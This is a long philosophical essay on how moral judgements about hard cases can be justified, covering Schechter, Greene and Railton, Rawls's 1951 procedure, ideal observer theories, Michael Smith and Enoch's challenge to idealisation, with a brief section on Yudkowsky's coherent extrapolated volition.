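Schechter finds the same requirement in mathematics. A person who knows the axioms cannot justifiably leap to a difficult theorem without some appreciation of a proof or another argument for it. Most people who believe such theorems rely on testimony instead. Likewise, a scientist cannot justifiably leap from a mass of data to a complex theory without seeing which data matter and how they support it. By justified belief Schechter means belief that is responsibly held, and in all these cases the jump is too large for a responsible thinker to make.

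Schechter acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining why, but the considerations in the school case help to make the choice right or wrong, so he asks for more in ethics than in mathematics. Mathematicians can also check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable procedure for checking whether a parent has given the right weight to other people's children.

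Judgements of taste, unlike moral judgements about hard cases, don't need supporting considerations. If you find durians delicious, you may believe that they are delicious without identifying and weighing the relevant features of their flavour. A whisky connoisseur may have such reasons, but other drinkers don't need them. Schechter takes this contrast as some support for moral realism. He suggests that we need supporting considerations in science and mathematics because our beliefs there aim at an independent truth, and that the same explanation probably holds for ethics.

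This argument is weaker than the principle itself. Perhaps we expect reasons for moral verdicts because they make demands on other people, who can fairly ask why they should comply. My liking durians, by contrast, doesn't require anyone else to eat them. Schechter could reply that his explanation also covers mathematics, while this one does not. That counts in favour of his explanation, but the requirement to give reasons could have different sources in different subjects.

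### Children, flashes of insight and moral understanding

One objection is that the principle asks too much of ordinary thinkers, especially children. Schechter replies that fairly young children can grasp the relevant considerations in cases that are not too difficult, even if they cannot explain them, just as a child can reason through something like a proof without being able to communicate it. Very young children who cannot grasp the considerations can still have justified beliefs through testimony.

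A harder objection appeals to flashes of insight. The mathematician Ramanujan is famous for stating complex identities without any idea of their proofs, and a moral verdict can also arrive suddenly. Schechter answers that the person may come to appreciate the considerations in the same flash. If only the verdict arrives, a person who has checked earlier insights and found them correct has reason to trust this one, but the justification then comes partly from that track record. Without a track record, the verdict is a guess, and Schechter knows of no clear case in which it would be justified.

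The appeal to a track record works better for Ramanujan than for a moral thinker, because other mathematicians could look for proofs of his identities. To check a moral insight offered without an argument about a hard case, someone would have to think the case through, and careful people who do so often disagree. A person's intuitions might have a record of matching their own later reflection, but that record is only as reliable as the reflection.

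A rival proposal draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. On her account, understanding why an act is wrong consists of being able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in your own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, supply the reasons when given the conclusion, and do the same for similar cases. Hills regards such understanding as the ideal for moral belief because she thinks morally worthy action requires it. She does not make it a condition of justified belief, but someone could extend her view to do so.

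Schechter objects that a person can be hopeless at explaining things and still have a justified belief. Hills also describes an implicit kind of understanding, which requires only the ability to draw the right conclusions in this case and similar ones. Schechter thinks this is unnecessary too, because someone might see exactly why one act is wrong but be unable to judge similar cases, like a pupil who can solve one mathematical problem but not a closely related one. He also thinks it is insufficient. If the right answers across some range of cases followed a simple pattern, a person's brain could be hardwired to produce them without the person having any idea what mattered.

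The blind-spot example is less convincing than the hardwired-brain example. If a parent weighs fairness against loyalty correctly in one case but cannot do so when a trivial detail changes, we may doubt that they ever appreciated how the two considerations bear on the choice. Schechter himself calls success across cases a typical symptom of appreciation. The abilities Hills describes may therefore be a good practical test of appreciation, even if they are not what justifies the belief.

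Schechter also doubts that worthy action and justified belief have the same requirements. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong. His action can deserve moral credit even though his beliefs about what morality requires are badly reasoned.

### Trouble for intuitionists and reliabilists

If Schechter is right, Huemer's principle of trusting appearances (phenomenal conservatism) needs a restriction. The public school could seem the better choice to someone who does not appreciate any of the relevant considerations. Schechter allows that this seeming might provide a little justification, but not enough to justify the belief. An intuitionist therefore has to explain why such seemings cannot occur or why they do not justify belief.

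Intuitionists can partly answer this by saying that people who know a question is hard usually also know that there are considerations on both sides and that thoughtful people disagree, which gives them a reason to doubt a bare impression. But this answer does not cover a person who doesn't know the question is hard. A simple intuitionist would have to say that this person's ignorance leaves their belief justified, and it is difficult to see why knowing less should put them in a better position.

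Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that tends to produce true beliefs. Schechter imagines that it is wrong to eat exactly those animals that have a certain physiological feature. Someone is hardwired to infer that meat is wrong to eat if it came from an animal with that feature. This rule never gives them a false belief, so a simple reliabilist must call their beliefs justified. Schechter thinks they are unjustified, because the person has no idea why the feature matters.

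A reliabilist could accept that the hardwired person's beliefs are justified. Schechter cannot do much to rebut this, because his principle rests on intuitions about cases. He says he has no "fancy philosophical argument" for it and that it seems evident on reflection. His use of intuition here is consistent, since he does not reject intuitions in general. But the school case is a much better basis for the principle than the case of the hardwired eater. Most of us have met people who announce a verdict on a difficult question without having thought about it, and we do not take their confidence seriously, whereas nobody has met a person with an infallible rule about meat. Schechter suspects that difficult questions about justification work much as difficult moral questions do. If so, whether the hardwired person is justified may itself be a hard question, and an unreflective intuition would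 not be enough to answer it.

### Greene on unfamiliar problems

The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose brain-imaging research Singer used, distrusts some intuitions for a different reason. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he argues that automatic emotional responses are unreliable guides to unfamiliar problems. He defines these as problems "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" (quoted in Dale 2020, *Neurons and normativity*), and his examples include climate change, global poverty and trolley dilemmas. He recommends conscious reasoning for such problems and argues that this favours consequentialism, because brain imaging links consequentialist judgements to reasoning, and judgements based on rights and duties to emotion. Dale disputes the neuroscience, objecting for instance that Greene's reasoning network includes the posterior cingulate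 cortex, which is mainly associated with emotion. Greene's point about unfamiliar problems does not depend on this evidence.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, explains the unreliability by distinguishing two kinds of learning. In model-based learning, an animal builds a picture of what leads to what and uses it to choose. In model-free learning, it attaches good or bad feelings directly to actions that led to reward or punishment. Experimenters have trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed them until they lost interest in it. Under some conditions, the rats pressed the lever again when put back in the apparatus, because pressing still felt like the thing to do even though they no longer wanted the food.

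Greene thinks our reaction to the footbridge case is similar. We have learned, directly or through other people, to recoil from violence because it usually turns out badly. But in this case, by stipulation, pushing a man to his death will have the best possible result, which reverses the connection we learned. Although our horror is an excellent guide to everyday life, on this view it is no guide to the footbridge case.

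The argument assumes that the horror is useful only as a sign of bad consequences. A critic might say that we are horrified by something else, such as using the man as a means, which the stipulation about consequences does not remove. Greene's account of how we learned the reaction does not refute this objection, though it may debunk the reaction, as Singer's evolutionary account is meant to.

### Trained intuitions

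Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cites research suggesting that the affective system learns flexibly, and he rejects the view that emotional responses are crude reflexes. His main example, as Greene retells it, is a fictional defence lawyer who senses that her meticulous presentation isn't reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins the case. Her sense of the jury comes from long experience, and she uses it together with conscious thought, each continually informing the other.

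Railton (2017) adds evidence in *Moral Learning* that such learning can go beyond past rewards. When rats rest after exploring a maze, their brain activity traces routes through it, including shortcuts they have never taken. By eight months, infants who watch a puppet show prefer a puppet that hinders a troublemaker to one that helps it. Railton thinks that infants build models of other people's aims, benefits and harms much as animals build maps of space. If moral intuitions come from such models, some could apply sensibly to new situations.

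Greene accepts much of this but separates flexibility in learning an intuition from flexibility in using it. A lifetime of varied experience may have shaped your horror at pushing the man. You can overrule that horror, but you can't make it go away just because the details of the case have changed. Learning also requires good feedback. Greene imagines a prosecutor who reads the jury even better than Railton's lawyer does and plays on its racial prejudice to convict an innocent man. He is attuned to what persuades people rather than to what is just.

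Railton agrees that intuitions are only as good as the experience behind them, and Greene describes their dispute as one of emphasis. Greene is more pessimistic because he wants ethics to resolve controversies. He argues that when moral intuitions conflict, at least half of them must be wrong. At least one of two opposing answers must be wrong, but nine people out of ten might still hold the right one. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* is closer to Greene's view, concluding that philosophers who rely on their intuitions must give reasons to trust them, even if those intuitions come from sophisticated learning.

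For hard cases, I would add, the main problem is the lack of feedback.

 

The lawyer finds out whether juries acquit her clients. Parents who choose a private school find out how their child does there, but they can't learn from later events whether they gave the right weight to the children left behind. Greene quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on the person's opportunity to learn its regularities. Parents can meet those conditions when predicting which school will suit their child, but it is much less clear that anyone meets them when weighing one child's interests against another's.

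### Hard cases need not be unfamiliar

Everyone has had plenty of practice dealing with minor rudeness, but Schechter counts how to respond to it among his hard questions. Huemer's case of a trolley heading for either five people or a pile of sand is easy, even though it is unfamiliar to almost everyone. According to Dale, Greene treats serious disagreement as a sign that a problem is unfamiliar. Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too. Disagreement is better evidence that a question is hard than that it is unfamiliar, though people may also disagree because some of them are biased or misinformed.

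"Unfamiliar" is also difficult to define. Dale points out that a climate scientist's daughter may have grown up thinking about climate change while her friend has hardly considered it. A strange case can also have ordinary parts. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* notes that most people facing the footbridge dilemma have already experienced betrayal, using others or being used, and situations with no entirely good option. Dale concludes that we should abandon the concept of unfamiliarity. But we can often ask the narrower question of whether a case breaks the connection that made a reaction useful. The footbridge case clearly does if the reaction is a learned response to harmful violence. The sand case does not, since our wish to save the five people works there as it does anywhere else.

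Schechter and Greene therefore identify different faults. A person who thinks carefully about the footbridge case can appreciate the considerations on both sides and so meet Schechter's condition, which is necessary but not sufficient for justification. If Greene is right, horror may still distort how the person weighs those considerations, and longer deliberation may not correct this. With minor rudeness, a person's reactions may be well trained by years of experience, but a verdict about a difficult incident would still fail Schechter's condition if the person reached it without appreciating the considerations on both sides.

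### Full information and borrowed verdicts

Schechter does not discuss ideal judges, but his argument implies that full information alone need not make a hard case easy. The parents already have all the non-moral facts, and they still have to work out which ones matter and how much. An imagined judge given the same facts would have the same work to do. For the judge's verdict to be worth having, the judge needs some ability to appreciate and weigh considerations, as well as knowledge of the facts.

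The other implication concerns people who learn the judge's verdict but not the reasons for it. Suppose the parents learn from a reliable report that a fully informed and careful judge would choose the public school. They could be justified in believing that this is the right choice, but only in the way that testimony justifies belief. Some philosophers doubt that testimony can give us moral knowledge, though Schechter thinks there are strong reasons to believe it can. But the parents would not know what had decided the matter, so they could not tell whether the verdict would change if the private school offered their child a scholarship. In real life, parents get no such report. If they want to know what an ideal judge would say, they have to predict it, and unless they have some other evidence about the verdict, they can do that only by weighing the considerations themselves.

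## How judgement under ideal conditions is meant to settle hard cases

Parents who cannot consult an ideal judge can still consult good judges, and the political philosopher John Rawls based a procedure for ethics on such people. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looks for a reasonable method of deciding, in at least some cases, which interests should have priority when they conflict. He thinks moral knowledge is objective if such a method exists, however much moral codes vary around the world.

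Rawls hopes to find moral principles in the same way we find the rules of inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a theory. We find those rules by looking at how sensible people weigh evidence in daily life and in science, and then we apply them to evidence that puzzles us.

### Rawls's judges and their judgements

For Rawls, a competent moral judge is a fairly ordinary person. They have normal intelligence, know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and know the facts of the case. They are also reasonable, which means they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, will reconsider an opinion, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They understand the interests at stake, either from experience or by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them, and they consider each one as carefully as if it were their own.

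Rawls chooses these traits because they generally help people find things out, and none of them is a moral opinion. He wants to call a principle reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it, which would be circular if accepting the principle made them competent. He contrasts his approach with ideologies that credit one race or class with special access to the truth. Sympathy is less clearly an aid to finding things out than the other traits. A person could be an excellent investigator without giving other people's interests the same care as their own, and an aristocrat who thought peasants' interests unimportant would object to the requirement. Rawls includes sympathy because we believe that fair decisions depend on it, which is a modest moral assumption.

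Competent people sometimes judge badly, so Rawls sets seven conditions for what he calls a considered judgement:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests.
- The judge has looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain.
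- The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way.
- The judge has not reached the verdict by systematically applying ethical principles, although they may have thought about it for a long time and used a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises".

The last condition is there because we cannot honestly test a principle on verdicts that it produced.

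Rawls also prefers cases that are likely to arise in ordinary life and are not "especially difficult". The requirements of certainty and stability exclude most hard cases anyway. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, none of them has made a considered judgement. More surprisingly, the requirement that the conflict be actual rules out imaginary cases. Singer's students' verdict on his story about the pond could not count, though a competent judge's verdict on a real rescue could.

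### From easy cases to hard ones

The next step is to look for principles that reproduce the considered judgements. A set of principles succeeds if any competent person who applied it intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts as the judges. Rawls calls such a set an explication. The judges need not have had the principles in mind, and it doesn't matter what caused their judgements. The principles must be expressible in ordinary language, and there should be few of them, since we learn nothing from a separate principle for each case.

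One reason to accept the principles is that they reproduce the judgements, because individual biases should tend to cancel out across many judges and cases. Competent judges should also come to accept the principles after open discussion. A good principle should sometimes override a judgement that conflicts with it. For example, people often blame others for character traits that those others would have had whatever they chose. When someone points out that this blame breaks a rule the people blaming accept, they frequently withdraw it.

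For hard cases, the most important test of a principle is whether it can resolve existing controversies and new difficulties in a way that seems acceptable, after criticism and discussion, to all or nearly all competent judges. Rawls compares this to a scientific theory's ability to predict facts that nobody knew when it was proposed. He mentions punishment as a long-standing problem that could test a principle.

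We trust the judges' confident verdicts on easy, familiar conflicts, so we have some reason to trust a principle that explains those verdicts, and therefore some reason to trust what it implies about a hard conflict that perplexes us. When this works, a parent who applies the principle can see what decided the matter, and so has what Schechter finds missing in a borrowed verdict.

A weakness of Rawls's procedure is that several principles can fit the same easy cases but give different answers in a hard one. Singer's broad principle and a narrower one about emergencies, for example, both fit the pond case. Simplicity is some reason to prefer one, but the simpler principle could still be wrong. Rawls's main safeguard is that competent judges examine the result. His procedure therefore depends more on judgement about hard cases than it first appears to, since the judges who supply the initial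 evidence must also approve the answer. If they remain divided once they see what a principle implies, the case stays open. Rawls does not expect to resolve everything, and he advises working through ethics "piece by piece".

In the second half of the paper, Rawls proposes seven principles for adjudicating claims. Under one, every claim deserves to be met unless meeting it would interfere with another claim. Under another, we need good evidence of direct and substantial interference before denying one claim for the sake of another. If equally strong claims cannot all be met, we should use an arbitrary but impartial method, such as drawing cards.

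Rawls applies two of these principles to freedom of belief. The Inquisition defended itself by arguing that heretics increased the number of the damned. There was no good inductive evidence for this, so its proceedings were unjust. Suppressing every belief that lacks evidence would also be unjust, since merely holding such a belief need not affect anyone else. He concludes that people may believe what they like but may not put others at risk by acting on beliefs that they cannot support.

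This is the paper's only worked example, and Rawls chose it because people who had thought about the question already had a well-established answer. It shows that his principles can reproduce a settled verdict, but not that they can resolve a dispute among competent judges. He leaves the problem of punishment unsolved.

### Reflective equilibrium

By the time he published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, Rawls had developed this approach into what he called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between our considered judgements about cases and the principles we believe govern them. When the two conflict, we revise whichever we are less confident about and continue until everything fits. The 1951 paper already allowed a principle to overturn a judgement, but only as one test among several. In the later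 method, revising both judgements and principles is routine.

From 1974, Rawls also accepted considered judgements at every level of generality as evidence, so the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust can count directly, alongside judgements about particular cases. Philosophers who use the method today also test principles on imaginary cases, which the 1951 paper excluded.

The method has two versions. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that organise their own considered judgements, much as a linguist writes a grammar that describes how someone speaks. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out that these principles extend the person's judgement into areas where the person was not confident at first. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival moral views and the arguments for them. Otherwise, they might keep their principles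 only because they had never considered a better alternative.

The biggest change for hard cases is that one person can now start from their own convictions, whereas in 1951 the evidence was what many competent people agreed on. One person can therefore reach an answer about meat while their neighbours reach a different one, but the answer has correspondingly less support. Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, observes that if two people begin with different confident judgements, the method may count both as justified. The method also doesn't prevent someone from starting with an appalling conviction and keeping it to the end. Even a single person's conclusions might depend on the order in which they met the arguments, a problem known as path dependence.

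### Firth's ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth idealised the judge much further. His 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* is about what moral statements mean. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth proposed that to apply a moral term to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth worked out the observer's traits by considering what we look for in a good moral judge and what we try to correct in ourselves.

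We distrust verdicts that people reach in ignorance, so the observer knows all the non-moral facts. Firth does not limit this knowledge to relevant facts, because deciding which facts are relevant is already part of the moral question. The observer is also "omnipercipient", able to vividly imagine every fact and possible consequence. This matters because people can know a fact without taking it in, as when an official reads a casualty figure and feels nothing.

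Firth makes the observer disinterested, with no special attachment to particular people or things, to exclude favouritism. The observer is also dispassionate, and so free of emotions such as jealousy and personal hatred. Finally, the observer is consistent, reacting to the same act in the same way every time, because we treat wavering as a sign of error.

The observer is otherwise a normal human being. This matters because knowledge and impartiality alone would not make anyone approve or disapprove of anything, so the reactions have to come from the rest of the observer's psychology. Firth admitted that his description was "a partial description of God", but it is odd to combine godlike traits with ordinary human reactions. His theory also depends on every ideal observer having the same reactions.

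Firth considered giving his ideal observer love and compassion but decided against it. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his reason, that these virtues may make someone a better person without making them a better judge. Firth thought they contribute to judgement only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Campbell's own observer knows all the relevant facts, is rational and benevolent, and otherwise has the simplest psychology that these traits allow. By benevolence he means an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. He arrives at a form of utilitarianism on which only welfare has basic moral value. The many people who reject that theory could fairly object that his choice of traits was not morally neutral.

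Ben-Moshe instead objects that Firth's observer is so unlike us that it is unclear how we could know its reactions or why they should matter to us. He prefers the impartial spectator that Adam Smith described in the eighteenth century. On Adam Smith's account, we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes, discover that real onlookers can be biased or misinformed, and begin to imagine one who is neither. At first this spectator may only apply our own society's standards fairly. In a slaveholding society, it might consider only the interests of other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe argues that a fully impartial spectator would consider everyone whom an act affects, and would therefore condemn slavery. He writes about people, and we need more than impartiality to decide whether "everyone" includes animals such as lambs.

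### Brandt's qualified attitudes

Richard Brandt admired Firth's theory. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall 2006) quotes a passage in which he credits it with explaining how people can disagree about an act even when they agree about its nature, and why we value advice from people who are knowledgeable and impartial. But in his 1959 book *Ethical Theory*, Brandt used idealisation far more to test moral judgements than to define moral words. His Qualified Attitude Method starts with the attitudes people actually have and discounts those that don't qualify. An attitude qualifies if it is impartial and informed, does not result from an abnormal state of mind, and is compatible with a consistent and general set of principles.

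A few years later, Brandt (1963) gave a related formula in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*. An attitude is rational for a person if they would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all available relevant knowledge vividly before them and without making any logical mistake. His example is someone who prefers one good to another when they can have either today. If they adjust for the risk of dying first and for any unpleasantness in waiting, Brandt thinks full knowledge would prevent them from reversing the preference merely because the preferred good comes next week. In his view, people who do reverse it are failing to imagine the later experience properly, or forgetting that it will be theirs.

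This preference concerns only one person's own good. To reach morality, Brandt asks which rules a rational person with a normal degree of concern for others would want in people's consciences or in the law. He acknowledges that we might rationally support a rule that forbids something it would be rational for us to do. He also calls it a "large and programmatic claim" that normal, knowledgeable people would share many attitudes, and concedes that we have little knowledge of this kind.

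### Smith on what fully rational people would want

Michael Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* connects rightness with reasons for action, and reasons with what we would want if we were fully rational. Strandberg's *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (2024) sets out the resulting analysis, on which an act is right in certain circumstances if and only if it is the kind of act that morality is about and we would want ourselves to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational. The first condition is needed because fully rational people would also want many things that have nothing to do with morality.

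A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly and choosing effective means. It also requires desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, adds that Smith rules out depression, apathy and similar conditions.

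Smith treats the fully rational self as an adviser, not an example to copy. The difference matters when we have weaknesses that our ideal selves lack. For example, someone might be unable to eat one carefully reared lamb chop without going back to buying factory-farmed meat. Their ideal self could eat the chop and stop there, but might still want the actual person not to eat it.

The most demanding part of the analysis is convergence, Smith's claim that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. Otherwise, he argued, our reasons would depend on the desires we happened to start with and so be arbitrary. Sobel objects that his liking for chocolate ice cream gives him a reason to choose it, even though he could be perfectly rational without that liking.

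Smith can accept this reason by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar. But Sobel points out that not all preferences work this way. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Gibbard calls preferences like the one against cruelty ideals. For Smith's kind of convergence, fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and also share the same ideals.

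When he wrote the book, Smith hoped that moral arguments would improve and convictions would move closer together as religious influence declined and people became better at critical thinking. Derek Parfit later defended a similar hope for moral beliefs. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concludes that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises carefully and find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian, while the other bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. To show that either falls short of the ideal, we would need to know which premises an ideal reasoner would accept, which is what the argument was meant to establish. In 1994 Smith had suggested that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance,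 but he now admits that he could not define these faults without assuming the right answer.

Smith has since tried to derive morality from what it takes to be an agent, a being that acts on its beliefs and desires. This approach doesn't rely on Singer's or Scanlon's moral premises. But Smith describes the result as including two moral principles that we have to weigh against each other, one resembling a principle of duty and the other concerned with good outcomes. Even if his argument succeeds, some hard cases will still require this weighing.

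### The lamb before three kinds of judge

The lamb from the meat example is a good test of these proposals. Everyone involved knows that it has grazed contentedly and will die without pain or fear. They also know that it would graze for years more if nobody killed it, but would never have existed if nobody ate lamb.

Under Rawls's procedure, we would set aside the verdict of the farmer, who has money at stake, and expect judges who love lamb to watch for their own bias. Judges would also try to imagine the animal's life. These steps address ignorance and the most obvious partiality. If competent judges still disagreed, there would be no considered judgement about the lamb, and we would turn to principles based on cases where they agree.

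Suppose they agree that it is wrong to torture a cat. That judgement fits both a principle on which only an animal's suffering counts and one on which the loss of a good future counts too. If they are equally sure that painlessly killing a dog is worse than painlessly killing a lizard, we have some reason to prefer the second principle. We can't infer from either judgement how much a lamb's lost years count against a meal, or whether it matters that the lamb would not otherwise have existed. The procedure could therefore narrow the dispute considerably without settling how much weight each consideration should get.

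Taken literally, Rawls's own principles give a quicker answer, but for a bad reason. He defines an interest as a need, want or liking that someone puts forward as a claim, and questions of justice arise only when the claims of two or more *persons* conflict. The lamb is not a person and cannot make a claim, so the diner's claim would succeed unless it interfered with another person's. The case would look easy only because the lamb had no claim to weigh against the diner's.

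We could extend the principles by letting someone make claims on the lamb's behalf. Rawls measures the strength of a claim by how far the person making it has the need, want or liking that the good can satisfy. Judges would then have to decide whether an animal that cannot think beyond the immediate future needs or wants the years it will lose. That question is already part of the disagreement about benign carnivorism.

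Firth's observer would know everything about the lamb and imagine its grazing as vividly as the diner's enjoyment. The observer would have no fondness for this particular lamb and no farm to protect, and would react the same way to a pig or a dog if the relevant facts were the same. These conditions remove ignorance, favouritism, failures of imagination and inconsistency. But disinterestedness in Firth's sense rules out attachment to particular individuals, so it seems to leave room for a general preference for human beings. Part of the disagreement is whether that preference is a bias or a sound judgement. The observer's reaction would depend on what normal human psychology produces once these faults are gone, which we cannot learn from Firth's description.

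Campbell's benevolent observer would at least care about the lamb, because lambs are conscious. Only welfare matters to this observer, so the question would become which practice produces the most welfare. That would make the question of eating meat easier to settle for people who already think only welfare matters. Someone who thinks it is wrong to kill a healthy animal for food, even when doing so increases total welfare, would say that Campbell had already answered the question by choosing benevolence as the observer's trait.

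On Smith's analysis, each of us considers what our fully rational self would want. Someone who dotes on their dog and never thinks about lambs would be under pressure to find a relevant difference between the animals or change one of these attitudes. Liking the taste of lamb would become a circumstance to take into account, like preferring wine to beer. This removes a good deal of confusion, but one person may still coherently oppose cutting short any good life while another coherently objects only to suffering. Both positions are ideals in Gibbard's sense, since each person would want to keep to theirs even if their tastes changed. If they still disagreed when fully rational, then on Smith's 1994 view neither person's desire would give them a reason, and nothing would make eating the lamb right or wrong.

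In all three proposals, idealisation works best on difficulties that come from ignorance, self-interest or muddle. These can be a large part of a hard case, and many actual disputes about meat might end without them. The competing considerations would still have to be weighed, and the proposals deal with this in different ways. Rawls hopes that principles from easier cases will help, Firth leaves it to the observer's reactions, and Smith relied on a convergence that he can no longer show would happen.

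### An application to artificial intelligence

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same idea to what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he proposed that it should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, the box he would want if he were better informed. The AI would act only where people's improved wishes agreed, and do less where they conflicted or were hard to predict. If humanity stayed divided about meat after this improvement, the AI would have no mandate to impose an answer. The lamb's wishes would count only as far as improved human beings wanted them to.

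### Whose judgement, and what it does

The proposals differ in whom they idealise and in what the resulting judgement is supposed to do.

| Proposal | Whose judgement counts | Improvements | Relation to moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's 1951 procedure | Real people of normal intelligence | Knowledge of the case, fairness, sympathy, agreement with other judges | Evidence for principles |
| Reflective equilibrium | Anyone, starting from their own convictions | Coherence and, in the wide version, acquaintance with rival views | Justifies belief |
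| Firth's ideal observer | An imaginary being | All non-moral facts, vivid imagination, impartiality, consistency | Constitutes it |
| Brandt's qualified attitudes | People with the attitudes they already have | Information, impartiality, a normal state of mind, consistent principles | Sets the standard for correct judgements |
| Smith's 1994 analysis | Each person's fully rational self | True beliefs, imagination, coherent desires | Constitutes it, if everyone converges |
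| Coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity as a whole | Knowledge, speed of thought, character, shared development | None directly, since it gives an AI its aim |

Rawls is the hardest to classify. In 1951 he chose the judgements "most likely to be correct", which sounds like a tracking view. But he also held that objectivity depends only on whether a reasonable procedure exists, and it didn't matter to him whether judgements came from insight into special moral facts or from emotion. Later he argued that we can justify moral beliefs without taking any position on what moral facts are, which Smith discusses as "the method of avoidance".

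On a tracking view, it is fairly easy to explain why the judge should be informed and impartial, since ignorance and bias make people miss the truth in every subject. Firth and Smith cannot give quite the same explanation, because on their theories there is no independent truth about the lamb for a biased judge to miss. The philosopher David Enoch has challenged defenders of such theories to explain why ideal responses should count for more than our actual ones.

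## Why ideal conditions should carry authority

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch challenges constituting views about morality, reasons for action and well-being. These include Firth's ideal observer theory and Smith's account of the fully rational self.

Anyone who ties morality to people's attitudes has a clear reason to idealise those attitudes. Suppose that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that any moral attitude you hold is then right for you. You can't be mistaken, so moral progress is impossible and there is no point in reflecting. If we use the attitudes of an improved version of you instead, you can be mistaken, because your actual attitudes may differ from the improved ones. Enoch agrees that theories based on actual attitudes give hopeless answers, but asks what entitles anyone to switch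 to improved ones.

### The watch

In Sobel's summary of the argument, Enoch uses the example of a watch to show when idealisation makes sense. The time doesn't depend on your watch, so the watch can be wrong, and charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make it more likely to be right.

If your watch determined the time and it stopped at ten past four, it would stay ten past four until the watch started again. In Enoch's words, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". You might still want a new battery so that time would move on, but you couldn't want one to make the watch more accurate.

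Enoch calls accuracy the "natural" reason to idealise, but only the tracking view can appeal to it. A defender of the constituting view might say that only the ideal watch sets the time, so an ordinary watch can still be wrong. But this restates the theory without explaining why the fully charged watch sets the time and not one that runs an hour fast.

### Right answers, ordinary practice and revision

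Another possible justification for idealising is that it gives the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could in principle give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. A list of all the wrong acts would also match our verdicts, but nobody thinks that acts are wrong because they are on a list. Enoch suspects that theorists start with actual responses and then idealise them to fix the bad results.

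Sobel doubts that this is what attracts people to idealisation. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, so anyone who hoped to rig a theory to produce their favourite answers would be foolish to choose this one. That is a good defence of the theorists' motives, but it doesn't show that their theory has a rationale.

The philosopher David Lewis appealed to how we ordinarily justify our beliefs about value. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we put more trust in the desires we have afterwards. Enoch accepts that we do this. But he thinks that ordinary people take values to be independent of their responses, so the best explanation is that they believe vivid imagination helps them detect those values. Even if they are wrong, a practice that rests on this belief can't support a theory that rejects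 it.

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen instead explains that we distrust desires based on poor acquaintance with their objects because acting on them leads to choices that don't satisfy us for long. This explanation is plausible when someone is choosing a house, since a buyer who never imagined the traffic will soon regret the purchase. It is less so when someone tries to think impartially about eating meat, because a biased conclusion may never disappoint the person who reaches it.

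Enoch finally considers a revisionary defence. Its supporters admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a replacement, which keeps the practice of testing attitudes against information and reflection but gives up independent values. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not count against this defence. He concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to justify idealising without being ad hoc. Sobel remarks that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Lewis, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their theories in a revisionary spirit. It helps Firth less, because his theory was about what our moral statements already mean.

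### The ice-cream test

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the best reason for idealising. Sobel defends subjectivism about well-being, the view that a person's desires determine what is good for that person. He explains the reason by describing a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses their palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each one. The testers vary the order, in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoils the first sample. They can also run the test double-blind, so that even its designer cannot steer it towards a particular flavour.

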